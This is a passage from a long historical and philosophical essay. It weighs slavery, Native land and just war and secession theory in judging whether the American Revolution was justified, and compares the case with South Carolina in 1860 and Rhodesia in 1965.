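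Dunmore's offer was a military measure. It did nothing for people whose owners were loyal, and he kept his own slaves. About 800 people reached him, by the historian Benjamin Quarles's count, and about 100 of those came with loyalist owners. The men served in what Dunmore called his Ethiopian Regiment. Many brought wives and children, to whom the proclamation promised nothing. The John Carter Brown Library's *Black Freedom in 1776* (2026) presents research by Adam McNeil, whose dissertation covers these fugitive women and the danger of re-enslavement they faced. Smallpox killed many of the fugitives before Dunmore gave up and left Virginia in the summer of 1776.

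Jefferson responded to Dunmore in the last and longest charge in his draft of the Declaration, which accused George III of waging "cruel war against human nature itself" by carrying Africans into slavery and vetoing colonial laws against the trade. America in Class' *where MEN should be bought & sold* notes that the same passage also accused the king of encouraging slaves to rise against their owners, so Jefferson was blaming him both for enslaving these people and for offering to free them.

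Congress struck the passage out. Jefferson wrote in his autobiography 45 years later that it did so to please South Carolina and Georgia, which wanted to keep importing slaves. He thought some northern delegates also "felt a little tender under those censures" because their people had carried slaves to others, according to the American Social History Project's *Thomas Jefferson Decries Slavery in a Draft of the Declaration of Independence*. John Adams remembered being delighted with the passage and certain that the southerners would never let it through, according to the Civitas Institute's *Jefferson’s Anti-Slavery Declaration*. Both men were recalling events decades later, but their accounts agree.

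The charge was partly true, since Virginia's assembly had asked the king in 1772 to let it limit the slave trade and he had refused. But no king had forced colonists to buy enslaved people, and the planters who voted for the petition had mixed motives. They already had more enslaved workers than they needed, and fewer imports would have raised the price of the people they owned.

Congress deleted the complaint that the king had helped to enslave Africans but kept a shorter complaint about his arming them, which accused him of having "excited domestic insurrections amongst us". Sandefur (2026), in *How the Slaveholding Founders Really Felt About Slavery*, reads this as a reference to Dunmore's proclamation. The complaint probably covered loyalist risings too, because Congress put it in place of a separate charge about those.

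### Was defending slavery a motive?

In August 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a set of essays named after the year a ship brought captive Africans to Virginia. In the opening essay, the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence. Five historians, including Gordon Wood and Sean Wilentz, asked for corrections, and the magazine's editor refused. Wood (2019) replied that he knew of no colonist who had said he wanted independence in order to keep his slaves. In March 2020 the magazine changed its wording to attribute the motive to "some of the colonists" instead of all of them. iMediaEthics' *NYTimes Clarifies 1619 Project Essay* prints the magazine's note on the change.

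One of the two claims in dispute is that colonists rebelled because they thought Britain was about to abolish slavery or the slave trade. Wilentz (2021), in *The 1619 project and living in truth*, called the 1619 Project essay's account of this threat "historical gibberish". He had argued earlier, partly from newspaper coverage, that Somerset's case caused little alarm in the colonies. A specialist in newspapers of the period answered in The Junto's *the 1619 project and the work of the historian* (2020) that Wilentz had handled this evidence badly. That may be so, and planters could also have read about the case in letters from London. But no British minister was proposing emancipation in 1776, and nobody has found many colonists who thought one was.

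The other claim, that southerners turned to independence because British officials were arming slaves against them, has much better support. Woody Holton, a historian at the University of South Carolina, collected evidence of white southerners' fears for his book *Liberty Is Sweet* (2021). Boston 1775's *British Policy and the Backlash* (2021) summarizes his argument that these fears had turned a significant number of southern leaders towards independence by early 1776.

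Six historians, including Wood, objected in an open letter excerpted by History News Network that Dunmore's proclamation "emphatically did not convince Virginia to break from the British Empire". Dunmore had already lost control of Virginia when he issued it, so it cannot explain why Virginians took up arms. Holton defended his position in *The Specter of Emancipation and the Road to Revolution*. An essay in Starting Points notes that the colonists fought for fifteen months before declaring independence, and that Dunmore made his offer during that time. The timing alone proves little, since the king ignored the Olive Branch Petition, Parliament passed the Prohibitory Act and Paine published *Common Sense* in the same months.

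But when Virginia's convention told its delegates in Congress on 15 May 1776 to propose independence, one reason it gave was that Dunmore was "tempting our Slaves by every artifice" to join him. Wood's statement that no colonist made the connection is therefore too strong.

In *These Truths* (2018), the Harvard historian Jill Lepore went further than Holton, writing that Dunmore's offer, rather than the taxes or the shots at Lexington, "tipped the scales in favor of American independence". *Lepore and Dunmore* (2021), a rebuttal on Akhil Amar's website, objects that her only proof is a letter of December 1775 in which Edward Rutledge of South Carolina predicted this effect. Rutledge's own conduct also counts against her claim. He had been asking for delay, and South Carolina, the state with the largest proportion of enslaved people, voted no when Congress took a preliminary vote on independence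 on 1 July 1776.

The white planters of Jamaica and Barbados had even more reason to fear a slave revolt, and they stayed in the empire partly because they relied on British troops to prevent one. Defending slavery could therefore be a reason to stay loyal. It also seems to have been one real motive for independence in Virginia and some of its neighbours after the war had started, but it had almost nothing to do with why Massachusetts farmers closed the courts in 1774. *Woody Holton's Not So Hidden History*, Econlib's review of *Liberty Is Sweet*, found the book more guarded than either its champions or its detractors had supposed. A critical review in The New York Review of Books describes a much stronger theory, that the Revolution was "in large measure a proslavery secession", which does not fit the events in New England.

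### Thousands who left

In June 1779 the British commander, Sir Henry Clinton, widened Dunmore's offer by promising refuge with the army to anyone who escaped from a rebel owner, whether or not they could fight.

Nobody knows how many enslaved people escaped. *'Domestic Insurrections Amongst Us'* (Turiano, 2017) finds that historians' estimates fall into two ranges, 10,000 to 40,000 and 80,000 to 120,000. The historian Simon Schama estimates 80,000 to 100,000.

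In an influential estimate, Jefferson told a historian that Virginia had lost about 30,000 slaves to Lord Cornwallis's army in 1781 and that about 27,000 of them had died of smallpox and fever. In the same letter, which Pybus quotes in *Jefferson's Faulty Math*, he said that he had lost about 30 of his own slaves and that 27 had died. His numbers for Virginia are exactly a thousand times the numbers for his own farms, which suggests that he multiplied rather than counted. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because he owed British merchants money and was using the losses to excuse his failure to pay.

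The population figures don't settle how many people fled either. An article on History News Network cites a fall in the Black share of South Carolina's population, from 60.5% in 1770 to 43.8% in 1790. Flight explains some of the fall, but white migrants were also moving into the backcountry, and the state had more enslaved people in 1790 than it had Black residents in 1780. The lower estimates look safer. Even 20,000 fugitives would roughly equal the population of Boston and its nearest towns.

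Others fought for the Americans. The usual estimate is 3,000 to 5,000 Black soldiers, though Davis (2023), in *Black Soldiers of Liberty*, warns that writers who repeat it seldom offer documentation. Some were already free, and others enlisted on a promise of freedom. Quarles thought enslaved people were loyal to neither country and took the best offer of liberty they could get. The historian Sylvia Frey calls the British reluctant, or at least strategic, emancipators, and they generally let loyalists keep their slaves.

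After Cornwallis surrendered at Yorktown in 1781, Washington ordered his troops to round up runaway slaves and hold them under guard for their owners (*The Yorktown Tragedy*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2021). The owners recovered hundreds of people, including five claimed by Jefferson and two women claimed by Washington (Lepore, *When America won its independence, what became of the slaves who fled*). Boston King, who had escaped from South Carolina, saw slaveholders in New York dragging people out of their beds.

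In the 1783 peace treaty, the British agreed to leave without "carrying away any Negroes". Their commander in New York, Sir Guy Carleton, decided this did not cover people who had accepted a British promise of freedom, since they were no longer anyone's property. He told Washington that handing them over would be a dishonourable breach of faith. His officers listed about 3,000 of them in a register called the Book of Negroes, and ships took most of them to Nova Scotia. The British also let departing loyalists take thousands of other people to the Caribbean as slaves.

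*Two Roads to Freedom* (Baltazar, 2026) follows two men from George Washington's plantation. William Lee, his valet, stayed with him through eight years of war and rode into New York beside him in November 1783, still a slave. Washington freed him only in his will. Harry Washington, who had run away to the British, had sailed from New York to Nova Scotia that summer as a free man. Life there was hard, and in 1792 he joined about 1,200 settlers who moved to Sierra Leone in West Africa, where a London company governed them. The New York Review of Books recounts that the company charged rent for land the settlers thought was theirs, and that its officials had little patience with their wish to govern themselves. In 1800 some of the settlers rebelled, and the company banished Harry Washington for taking part.

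### Petitions and emancipation in the North

Enslaved people in Massachusetts began petitioning for their freedom in January 1773, the same month Hutchinson argued with the House over Parliament's authority. That April, four enslaved men wrote to the House's members that they expected great things from people who had made such a noble stand against attempts to enslave them. The legislature did not act, and later petitions to General Gage also failed.

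In January 1777 Prince Hall, a free Black leather worker in Boston, and seven others again petitioned the Massachusetts legislature to free the enslaved. They wrote that every principle on which America had acted against Britain "pleads stronger than a thousand arguments" for the enslaved. The legislators debated a bill, asked Congress for its opinion, and dropped the matter because they did not want to offend the southern states during the war.

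The courts did more in Massachusetts, where the constitution of 1780 began by declaring all men "born free and equal". Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in the west of the state, heard people talking about this, found a lawyer and sued her owner in 1781. A jury freed her. In a 1783 case against the owner of a man named Quock Walker, Chief Justice William Cushing told the jury that slavery was incompatible with the constitution. The census of 1790 recorded no slaves in Massachusetts. Although the Declaration itself had freed nobody, its language, copied into the state's law, had helped to free people there within ten years.

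Elsewhere in the North, slavery ended slowly. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed no one who was already a slave. Children born after it passed were free in name but had to serve their mothers' owners until they were 28. Connecticut and Rhode Island passed similar laws in 1784, New York in 1799 and New Jersey in 1804. These laws spared owners most of the cost of emancipation, and some owners sold people south before they could claim their freedom.

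### Growth in the South

In 1782, Virginia made it easier for owners to free the people they enslaved. The state's free Black population rose from about 13,000 in 1790 to 31,000 in 1810, while its enslaved population grew by about 100,000. The Emancipator reports that George Wythe, a signer of the Declaration and later a judge, twice ruled that slavery violated the state's guarantee of liberty, but a higher court did not uphold his rulings.

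The figures in this table come from the census totals that UMBC reproduces.

| Enslaved people | 1790 | 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 0 | 0 |
| Pennsylvania | 3,707 | 795 |
| New York | 21,193 | 15,017 |
| Virginia | 292,627 | 392,518 |
| South Carolina | 107,094 | 196,365 |
| Georgia | 29,264 | 105,218 |
| Kentucky | 12,430 | 80,561 |
| All northern states | 40,086 | 27,081 |
| All southern states | 654,121 | 1,103,700 |

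The enslaved population of the southern states grew by about 35 times as much as that of the northern states fell. The Constitution of 1787 helped protect slavery in the South by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, requiring states to return runaways, and barring Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the earliest date allowed. South Carolina had reopened the trade in 1803 and imported tens of thousands of people before the ban took effect. The enslaved population kept growing after 1808, mainly through births.

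### Would the empire have ended it sooner?

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British empire in 1833, while the United States did not do so until 1865. Independence may therefore have kept Americans in slavery for an extra thirty years. If so, the Revolution did a huge wrong to people who had no say in it.

By 1833 the empire had already lost its largest group of slaveholders to American independence. To pass the law freeing about 800,000 people, mostly in the Caribbean, Parliament had to pay their owners £20 million and allow several years of forced apprenticeship. Virginia and South Carolina alone had about 785,000 enslaved people in 1830, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*. If the southern colonies had stayed, compensation would have cost far more, and American planters would have joined the West Indians in lobbying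 against abolition, with support from British mill owners who wanted cheap cotton.

White southerners might also have rebelled to keep their slaves, as they did in 1861. Emancipation might have come later in the North, because the Crown could have cancelled northern emancipation laws as it had cancelled Virginia's attempts to limit the slave trade. That delay would have affected fewer people, since about nine in ten Black Americans lived in the South.

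British rule could still have brought freedom earlier. Britain had a strong navy and a Parliament that claimed unlimited power, so it had the means to impose abolition on unwilling colonies. Congress lacked those means before the Civil War. But nobody in 1776 could have predicted that Parliament would use its power this way, so the possibility is little help in judging whether the patriots acted wrongly at the time. Enslaved people had more immediate evidence about which side would free them, and thousands acted on it.

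### The land beyond the line

Britain and the colonies made treaties with the Native nations, and few Native people thought of themselves as subjects of the king or of any colonial assembly.

In 1763, after an alliance of Native nations had attacked British forts around the Great Lakes, George III issued a proclamation that forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians and banned private purchases of Native land. His ministers mainly wanted to avoid the cost of another war. They meant to move the boundary west as the Crown acquired land by treaty, and in 1768 they bought a vast area south of the Ohio from the Iroquois, although the Shawnee hunted there and had not agreed to sell. The army rarely stopped squatters. George Washington, who was buying up western claims, privately called the proclamation a "temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians".

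The line still offered the Native nations some protection, and many colonists resented it. The essay in Starting Points lists Native land among the issues that had angered white Americans by the end of 1774. Congress included the grievance in the Declaration, complaining that the king had restricted new grants of land.

Near the end of its charges against the king, Congress accused him of bringing on the frontier "the merciless Indian Savages", and said their rule of war was to kill people of every age and sex. British officials did seek Native allies, and some of those allies killed settlers' families. But Congress was also recruiting Native allies, and the people it called savages were partly defending their own towns. When Cherokee warriors attacked settlements on their land in the summer of 1776, militia from four southern states burned dozens of Cherokee towns and the crops around them.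 The Cherokee gave up millions of acres in treaties the next year.

In 1779 Washington sent an army against the Iroquois nations that had sided with Britain. He ordered the "total destruction and devastation of their settlements" and the capture of prisoners "of every age and sex". His soldiers burned about forty towns and left thousands of people without food for the winter. Three years later, at Gnadenhutten in Ohio, Pennsylvania militiamen killed 96 unarmed Christian Delaware men, women and children who had stayed out of the war.

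Fighting for the Americans did not help Native nations much. The Oneida, an Iroquois nation, supplied the Americans and fought beside them, but New York acquired most of their land within a few years of the peace. Britain treated its own Native allies almost as badly. In the treaty of 1783, it gave the United States everything east of the Mississippi and south of the Great Lakes without consulting or mentioning the nations who lived there. Congress promised in 1787 never to take their land without their consent, except in lawful wars, but by 1795 its armies had forced a group of nations to sign away most of Ohio. South of the Ohio River, many of the settlers who followed brought slaves, so Kentucky's place in the table above partly reflects Native people's loss of land.

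British rule would probably have slowed this, but settlers had ignored the line under British rule too, and in Canada the Crown later acquired most Native land for itself. The case against the patriots is more direct here than the one about slavery in the empire, because many of them openly wanted to take western land and fought for it.

### Hypocrisy, an unjust cause, or a sound principle

Many of the patriots were hypocrites, and some knew it. Sandefur emphasises their guilt and self-awareness. Patrick Henry wrote in 1773 that he owned slaves because of the "general inconvenience" of living without them, and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it". This is damning about Henry, but it does not affect his arguments. A thief may rightly complain about being robbed, and Dulany's objection to virtual representation is no weaker because slaveholders repeated it. John Adams, who owned no slaves,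 made much the same case.

A critic who calls the cause itself unjust has to show that the rebels were fighting for something wrong. Some were, such as a planter who chose independence because Dunmore had armed slaves or a speculator who wanted Shawnee land, but a farmer who wanted the Massachusetts charter restored was not. Still, they all fought in one army and created one country, so any judgment of the war as a whole has to include the harm that some of them intended. Just war writers consider that harm under proportionality. The new southern governments also had a weak claim to act for "the people", since in South Carolina, for example, more than half of the people were enslaved.

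The Declaration's principle still holds, but it supports others' resistance better than it supported Congress's. Enslaved people lived under the absolute power that the colonists mostly feared, with no assemblies, no votes and, in the South, almost nobody to petition. If the colonists were entitled to take up arms in 1775, Harry Washington was at least as entitled to join the army fighting them. The Cherokee did not need a right of revolution, because defending their home against invaders was not a revolt against their own government. When Congress complained about "domestic insurrections" and "savages", it exaggerated and, worse, condemned people for claiming what the signers claimed for themselves.

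Baltazar points to Haiti, where enslaved people turned the language of revolution against slavery in the 1790s. Virginians feared the same at home. In August 1800 an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned to seize Richmond, the state capital, but a storm delayed him and informers gave him away. The state hanged about 26 men. According to a lawyer who spoke to an English traveller, one of the accused said in court that he had nothing more to offer in his defence than George Washington would have had if the British had caught him. When the governor asked Jefferson how many more to execute, Jefferson advised him to stop, writing that the world could not lose sight of "the rights of the two parties" or of what the losing side had wanted.

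## 1776 to 2026: just war and theories of revolution applied to the case

People with a just complaint may still have no right to kill over it. The best-known rules for when they have that right come from the just war tradition, which Christian writers developed from the fourth century onwards and international lawyers later adapted. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas required that a war have a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. Later writers added that it must be a last resort, have a reasonable prospect of success, and not do more harm than it prevents (proportionality). A war that fails any one of these criteria is unjust.

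Just war rules developed around wars between rulers and fit rebellions awkwardly. Aquinas thought sedition a grave sin but said that people who disturb a tyrant's rule are not guilty of it, unless they do the public more harm than the tyrant was doing. Both sides of the modern argument rely on him. Cooper and Dyer conclude in *Reason, Revelation, and Revolution* (2022) that the American Revolution was justifiable on his principles. John Keown, who disagrees, says that leading authorities on Aquinas have endorsed his paper.

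In *Was the American Revolution Just?* (2010), Mark Tooley, president of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, replied to that paper and reported that Keown thought the rebels might have met only two of the criteria, authority and prospect of success. The historian Gregg Frazer also found against the rebels in *The American Revolution: Not a Just War* (2015).

### Just cause

Keown applies sources that permit a war of defence only against damage that is "lasting, grave and certain". He argues in The American Spectator that a suspicion that Parliament might become tyrannical does not qualify, especially one that proved false. Tooley asked in the same magazine, in *Is Any War Just, Dr. Keown?*, whether he would accept any war as just. Keown answered there that the Allies were justified in fighting Germany and Japan because they were resisting attacks, whereas the colonists were resisting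 a tax.

Some defenders weaken their case with bad evidence. *Was the American Revolution a Just War?* (Patterson 2013) and *The American Revolution: A Just War?* (John Schindler 2026) both list the quartering of soldiers in private homes as a grievance, though Parliament's quartering laws did not allow it. Schindler also cites a Virginia charter of 1609 that forever freed the settlers from taxes on their goods. But an English court cancelled the Virginia Company's charter in 1624, and Pennsylvania's charter of 1681 expressly allowed taxes imposed by act of Parliament.

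J. Daryl Charles made a better argument in *Providence* in July 2026. He grants that the taxes were light and some of the patriots' fears were exaggerated, but says they were objecting to Parliament's authority. He adds that most colonists were Protestants outside the Church of England, whose ancestors had fled persecution. This helps explain their fear, but Parliament was not persecuting them. Charles admits that experts disagree. He and Mark David Hall edited a collection on America's wars, and its first chapter, by a historian at the US Air Force Academy, concludes that the revolutionaries should not have fought.

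Frazer treats the Coercive Acts as ordinary law enforcement. In an extract printed in *Frazer on whether the American Revolution was a "Just War"* (2015), he points out that the colonial authorities had punished nobody for burning the *Gaspee* or destroying the tea, and asks whether the United States would overlook such crimes today. The United States would not, but it would normally prosecute suspects rather than close a city's port. Frazer's argument supports making Boston pay for the tea, but does little to support rewriting the charter of a whole province.

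The strongest just cause was therefore the defence of self-government in Massachusetts against the soldiers Britain had sent to enforce the new laws. Gross (2026) argues in *Declaring "Revolution"* that the loss of the charter provoked the uprising and that the patriots took up arms to restore what they had before. Even after Lexington, colonists called town meetings in the king's name. The loss of self-government was a real injury with no end date, but it was political rather than physical.

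### Rightful authority

Frazer's main objection is that the rebels had no authority to start a war. In the passage reproduced in *Frazer on the AR as a Just War* (2016), he argues that they had a superior, since they admitted they were British subjects, and that neither their charters nor British law allowed them to declare war. Some critics reply that the law ranked above the king. In *Frazer Responds on Whether American Revolution Was a Just War* (2015), he answers that the law cannot interpret itself, and that people who claim the right to interpret it "make themselves the law". One critic replied that interpreting the law was a job for the courts, not the king. That is fair, but no British court had ruled for the colonists.

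Schindler thinks Congress easily met the requirement because the colonial legislatures had elected its members. But in most colonies, conventions or committees chose the delegates because the governors had dissolved the assemblies or refused to summon them. Congress was also not in session when the war began. The militia at Lexington answered to the Provincial Congress of Massachusetts, which the towns had elected in defiance of General Gage. Keown, more generous than Frazer, allows that the Continental Congress may have been a competent authority because mass meetings had chosen its members, who were mostly moderates and kept the war under control.

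An older theory, that lesser magistrates could overthrow a ruler but private people could not, might help the rebels. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez held it, as did some of Calvin's followers. Frazer denies that Calvin himself went so far, and says he meant only officials whose legal function was to restrain the king, much as Congress can now impeach a president. Frazer also read dozens of patriot sermons and found none that appealed to lesser magistrates, though he notes that John Adams had read an anonymous sixteenth-century French Protestant essay that did, and called it influential. The theory applies much better to an elected assembly than to a committee formed to inspect people's tea.

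Frazer then concedes that if Locke was right and British rule was tyrannical, the American people could create a new legislature with authority to defend them. So even on his account, Congress's authority depends partly on whether its cause was just.

### Last resort

The case for last resort is much stronger for the declaration of independence in July 1776 than for the start of the war in April 1775. Charles offers five pieces of evidence, and four date from after Lexington, including the Olive Branch Petition and Chatham's speech of November 1777. The fifth is Burke's plea for conciliation of 22 March 1775, which the Commons rejected. Rutt (2018), in *Justifying Revolution*, reviews a book of essays in which Jonathan Den Hartog defends the war partly because leaders such as John Jay of New York held out against separation for as long as they could. This is good evidence that they did not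 rush into independence, but by July 1776 Massachusetts had been fighting for more than a year.

Schindler has earlier evidence, including the petition that the First Continental Congress sent to the king in October 1774, which got no useful answer. But the colonists had not finished trying their own peaceful alternative, the boycott. Their ban on exports to Britain, potentially its most painful part, was not due to start until September 1775.

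In The American Spectator's *America's Just Revolution*, Tooley asks how much longer the colonists should have waited. He argues that if they had held back until British troops seized their weapons and imprisoned their leaders, they would have had neither an authority to lead them nor any prospect of success. This is his best point, because a people that keeps trying peaceful methods for too long may fail the other criteria.

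Keown replies that the rebels at Lexington and Concord were using lethal force to keep arms they had stolen. Tooley says that the taxpayers of Massachusetts had bought those arms for their own defence. Both accounts are partly true, because the Provincial Congress had been buying supplies, but patriots had also carried off cannon belonging to the province's militia. Whether taking the cannon was theft depends on who was entitled to govern the province, Gage or the Provincial Congress.

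The militiamen could still have let the soldiers take the supplies and continued the boycott. They would have risked losing the means to resist later, but they risked a war by fighting, and 122 people died that day. Neither choice was clearly unreasonable. Congress is harder to excuse for authorising an invasion of Canada ten weeks later, before it had sent its last petition.

### Prospect of success and right intention

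Keown rightly says that people have to judge the prospect of success at the start of a war, in answer to Tooley's suggestion that the rebels obviously had one because they won. He notes that to some who had been with Washington from the beginning, the result seemed "little short of a miracle", but he accepts that the rebels may have had a sufficient prospect of success. Schindler argues that in 1775 they could have known that Britain was weeks away by sea and had troops scattered round the world, that many colonists had fought in the last war, and that France was likely to help against an old enemy. He goes too far when he says that victory was only a matter of time, because Washington could not have trapped the British army at Yorktown without French ships.

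As evidence of right intention, defenders of the Revolution quote Congress's statement in July 1775 that the colonists fought "not for glory or for conquest". Congress had authorised the invasion of Canada nine days earlier. That may not quite have been conquest, since Congress hoped the Canadians would welcome its army and wanted to deny Britain a base. But some patriots also wanted western land, and some southerners wanted to stop Dunmore from arming the people they enslaved.

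Keown counts the later confiscation of loyalists' property and the exile of loyalists as further proof of bad intentions. Those were serious wrongs, but they are better evidence of how the patriots treated their enemies than of why Massachusetts resisted in 1775. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, describes a more general difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Revolutionaries often have no accepted way of settling what they are fighting for, so one war can have several aims, some just and others unjust. The American rebels had a Congress that could state an aim, though it could not make everyone share it.

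### What the war cost

By the usual estimate, about 25,000 American soldiers and sailors died, roughly 7,000 in battle and the rest of disease or as prisoners. That was about 1 percent of the population, which Tooley calculates would be two to three million Americans today. About 7,500 of Britain's German troops also died, mostly of disease. A smallpox epidemic, spread partly by the movement of armies, killed perhaps 130,000 people across North America between 1775 and 1782, many of them Native people who lived far from the fighting.

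Between 60,000 and 80,000 loyalists went into exile, and the people who stayed became poorer. Lindert and Williamson estimated that real income per head fell by roughly a fifth between 1774 and 1800, with the worst of the fall before 1790. The figures are rough, but even a much smaller fall would have cost the colonists far more than Parliament's taxes did.

Nobody in 1775 could have known these totals, but proportionality is about the harm people should expect, and the rebels could expect a long war if Britain chose to fight one. Keown adds that the war spread around the world and may have helped to bankrupt the French monarchy.

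Defenders usually weigh these costs against independence and everything that followed. In 1775, however, the colonists were fighting only to restore the rights they thought they had before 1763, and in early 1778 Britain offered them most of those rights. Parliament repealed the Massachusetts Government Act and gave up taxing the colonies for revenue, and the king sent commissioners to offer them self-government within the empire. Congress refused to negotiate unless Britain recognised independence or withdrew its forces, and the war lasted another five years.

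The rebels had reasons to refuse Britain's peace offer. A sovereign Parliament could take back whatever it gave, and Congress had just made an alliance with France that barred a separate peace. But after 1778 they were fighting for full independence, no longer to escape Parliament's taxes or recover a charter, so the further deaths have to be weighed against the difference between independence and what Britain had offered.

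Nobody knows how well the offer would have worked. Keown points out that Canada and India later became independent without a war. Canada is a useful example, although Britain granted it self-government only after rebellions there in 1837 and 1838. India did not become independent until 1947. The American war may also have changed British policy. Charles quotes Queen Elizabeth II, who said in Philadelphia in 1976 that Britain had learned from it "to respect the right of others to govern themselves".

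### What the disagreement turns on

Keown and Tooley agree about most of the events. They disagree mainly about just cause, particularly whether losing control of one's own government is an injury that people may kill to prevent. The answer affects the other criteria too. If the injury was small, almost any number of deaths was too many and the colonists should have kept petitioning for years. If it was grave, they had more reason to fight before Gage disarmed them.

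Modern philosophers discuss this question under the name of "lesser tyrannies", meaning regimes that deny people civil and political rights but do not kill, maim or enslave them. For white colonists, British rule before the war was a lesser tyranny at most. Buchanan's article describes several positions:

- David Rodin argues that people may use lethal force only against lethal force or enslavement. He would have a householder hide from an intruder rather than provoke a deadly fight. On this view the colonists had no just cause.
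- Jeff McMahan and Christopher Finlay think that people may fight a lesser tyranny if it threatens to kill those who resist it peacefully.
- Mattias Iser argues that political rights also give public recognition that people are one another's equals. A government that denies them as part of its basic structure may give people just cause for violent revolution.

Finlay's condition fits Massachusetts only in part. The crowds who closed the courts killed nobody, but they numbered in the thousands and many belonged to the militia. Gage's soldiers marched to Concord to seize weapons. They had orders not to harm the inhabitants but were plainly ready to shoot if resisted. Iser's argument gives more support to the colonists, since Parliament claimed power over them but gave them no vote, and far more to the people they enslaved.

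Keown's standard, that people may never kill for political rights alone, is probably too strict. It seems to imply that a country may not fight an invader who promises to hurt nobody and merely wants to rule it, a conclusion most people reject. But this shows only that the colonists could have had a just cause, not that a few months under the Coercive Acts were enough to give them one.

Rebels claim to act for the people, but Buchanan points out that a severe tyranny leaves the people no safe way to authorise anyone. The rebels with the best cause are therefore often the least able to show that they have authority, and he argues that in extreme cases they may act without it. The American colonists were in nearly the opposite position. Britain had let them elect assemblies and hold town meetings for generations, so they could easily choose leaders but had difficulty showing that they were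 oppressed. This may be why even Keown accepts Congress's authority while rejecting its cause.

He also distinguishes starting a revolution from joining one. A Pennsylvania farmer who took up his musket in 1777, with a British army marching on Philadelphia, could have been right to fight even if the men who began the war at Lexington were wrong.

### Secession, with and without a grievance

Because the Americans were secessionists, theories of secession apply to them more directly than theories of revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes two kinds of theory. Under remedial theories, a group may secede only as a last resort against serious injustice, while under primary right theories, some groups may secede without having suffered any injustice.

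Buchanan holds a remedial theory, which accepts three grounds for secession without the state's consent: large-scale and persistent violations of basic human rights, the unjust seizure of a legitimate state's territory, and, in certain cases, a state's persistent violation of an agreement to let a minority govern itself. Before the war, the white colonists could not claim either of the first two. The third fits the case of the Massachusetts charter fairly well, if a royal charter counts as an agreement, and the colonists treated it as one. Buchanan might also accept a state's refusal to negotiate about self-government as a ground, which would make the king's silence in August 1775 important.

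This gives Massachusetts a respectable case by 1776, though the violation was only two years old. Georgia's charter had lapsed long before, and Parliament had not changed its government. Georgia could claim to be helping Massachusetts, but that alone would justify an alliance more easily than secession.

The best-known primary right theory is the plebiscitary one, on which a majority in a territory may secede simply because it wants to. Speetzen and Wellman explain in *Choice Theories of Secession* that, on such a view, the group need not have been wronged. Congress would have had to show that most people wanted to leave and that the new states could do a government's job, but it would not have needed its twenty-seven charges.

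Congress could not easily have passed this test either. Nobody held a referendum, and active patriots may have been a minority even of white men. Women and enslaved people had no say. Many defenders of the theory also require a new state to protect the basic rights of everyone in it, which no state that kept slavery could do. Massachusetts comes closest to meeting the conditions, and South Carolina fails them completely. A consistent plebiscitarian would also have had to let loyalist Westchester secede from New York, provided the county could have governed itself.

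Other primary right theories give the right to secede to nations or distinct peoples. They fit 1776 poorly, because most white colonists had spent the previous ten years insisting that they were Englishmen.

Being permitted to secede is also different from having a right that obliges others not to interfere. Perhaps the colonists did no wrong by leaving, and Britain did no wrong by trying to keep them. Lind and Hutchinson would have said the colonists were wrong to leave, and Jefferson would have said Britain was wrong to try to keep them, but this view may describe the position in some of the quieter colonies quite well.

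### South Carolina, 1860

South Carolina seceded from the United States on 20 December 1860, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency. Four days later, its convention adopted a declaration of its reasons, which appealed to 1776. The delegates quoted the Declaration of Independence on the right of a people to alter or abolish a government that destroys the purposes they created it for, but left out its statement that all men are created equal. Many Confederates called their cause the Second American Revolution.

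The argument of South Carolina's secessionists was quite close in form to that of the Continental Congress. They described the Constitution as a compact and said that the northern states had broken it by refusing to return runaway slaves. They also objected that the North had elected a president "whose opinions and purposes are hostile to slavery", and they expected him to use federal power against it. They were claiming a right to prevent tyranny before it arrived, the kind of claim Bentham had ridiculed in 1776. South Carolina arguably had better evidence of a broken agreement than the colonists did, since the Constitution plainly required states to return runaways and some northern states were obstructing this.

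But white South Carolinians could check federal power. They had seats in Congress, and the three-fifths rule gave them more than their own numbers warranted. They had taken part in the election and lost it. Lincoln had not yet taken office, so he had done nothing to them.

The more important difference is what they wanted to protect. The northern states had broken their agreement by declining to help return people to slavery, but nobody can have a just grievance about that. On Buchanan's theory, South Carolina had no ground to secede, and on the plebiscitary theory, a convention of white men could not speak for a state where enslaved people made up 57% of the population.

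This distinguishes the secessionists of 1860 much more clearly from the Massachusetts rebels of 1776 than from the southern ones. South Carolina already had an enslaved majority in 1776, and the best defence of its rebellion is that the complaint against Parliament was not mainly about slavery.

### Rhodesia, 1965

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in southern Africa where white settlers had governed themselves since 1923. Britain would not grant it independence without progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, and his cabinet declared independence in a document that imitated the opening sentence of Jefferson's Declaration, about one people ending its political ties to another. The document left out equality and the consent of the governed, and ended with "God Save the Queen".

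The similarities to the American case are uncomfortable. The Rhodesian settlers had long experience of self-government and resented interference from London. They professed loyalty to the Crown while defying its ministers, much as Congress had in 1775. Like the Virginians, they said they were defending institutions their families had built.

But when Smith's government wrote of a "people", it meant the white settlers, who were only about one-twentieth of Rhodesia's population and wanted to go on ruling everyone else. Britain was asking them to share self-government rather than taking it away, so they were claiming the Declaration's right in order to deny it to others. The United Nations Security Council told governments not to recognise Smith's regime, and after a long guerrilla war the country became independent under majority rule in 1980.

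The declarations of South Carolina and Rhodesia show how much the reasoning of 1776 depends on its first step, the claim that people are equal. Without that claim, any group that already holds local power can call itself the people and call the loss of that power despotism. Accepting it leaves South Carolina and Rhodesia with no case, but it also means Congress has to explain why it spoke for hundreds of thousands of people it had never asked.

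### How treason became law

In the peace treaty of 1783, George III acknowledged the United States to be "free, sovereign and independent". The treaty also barred new prosecutions for anyone's part in the war, so Britain could no longer try its former rebels for treason.

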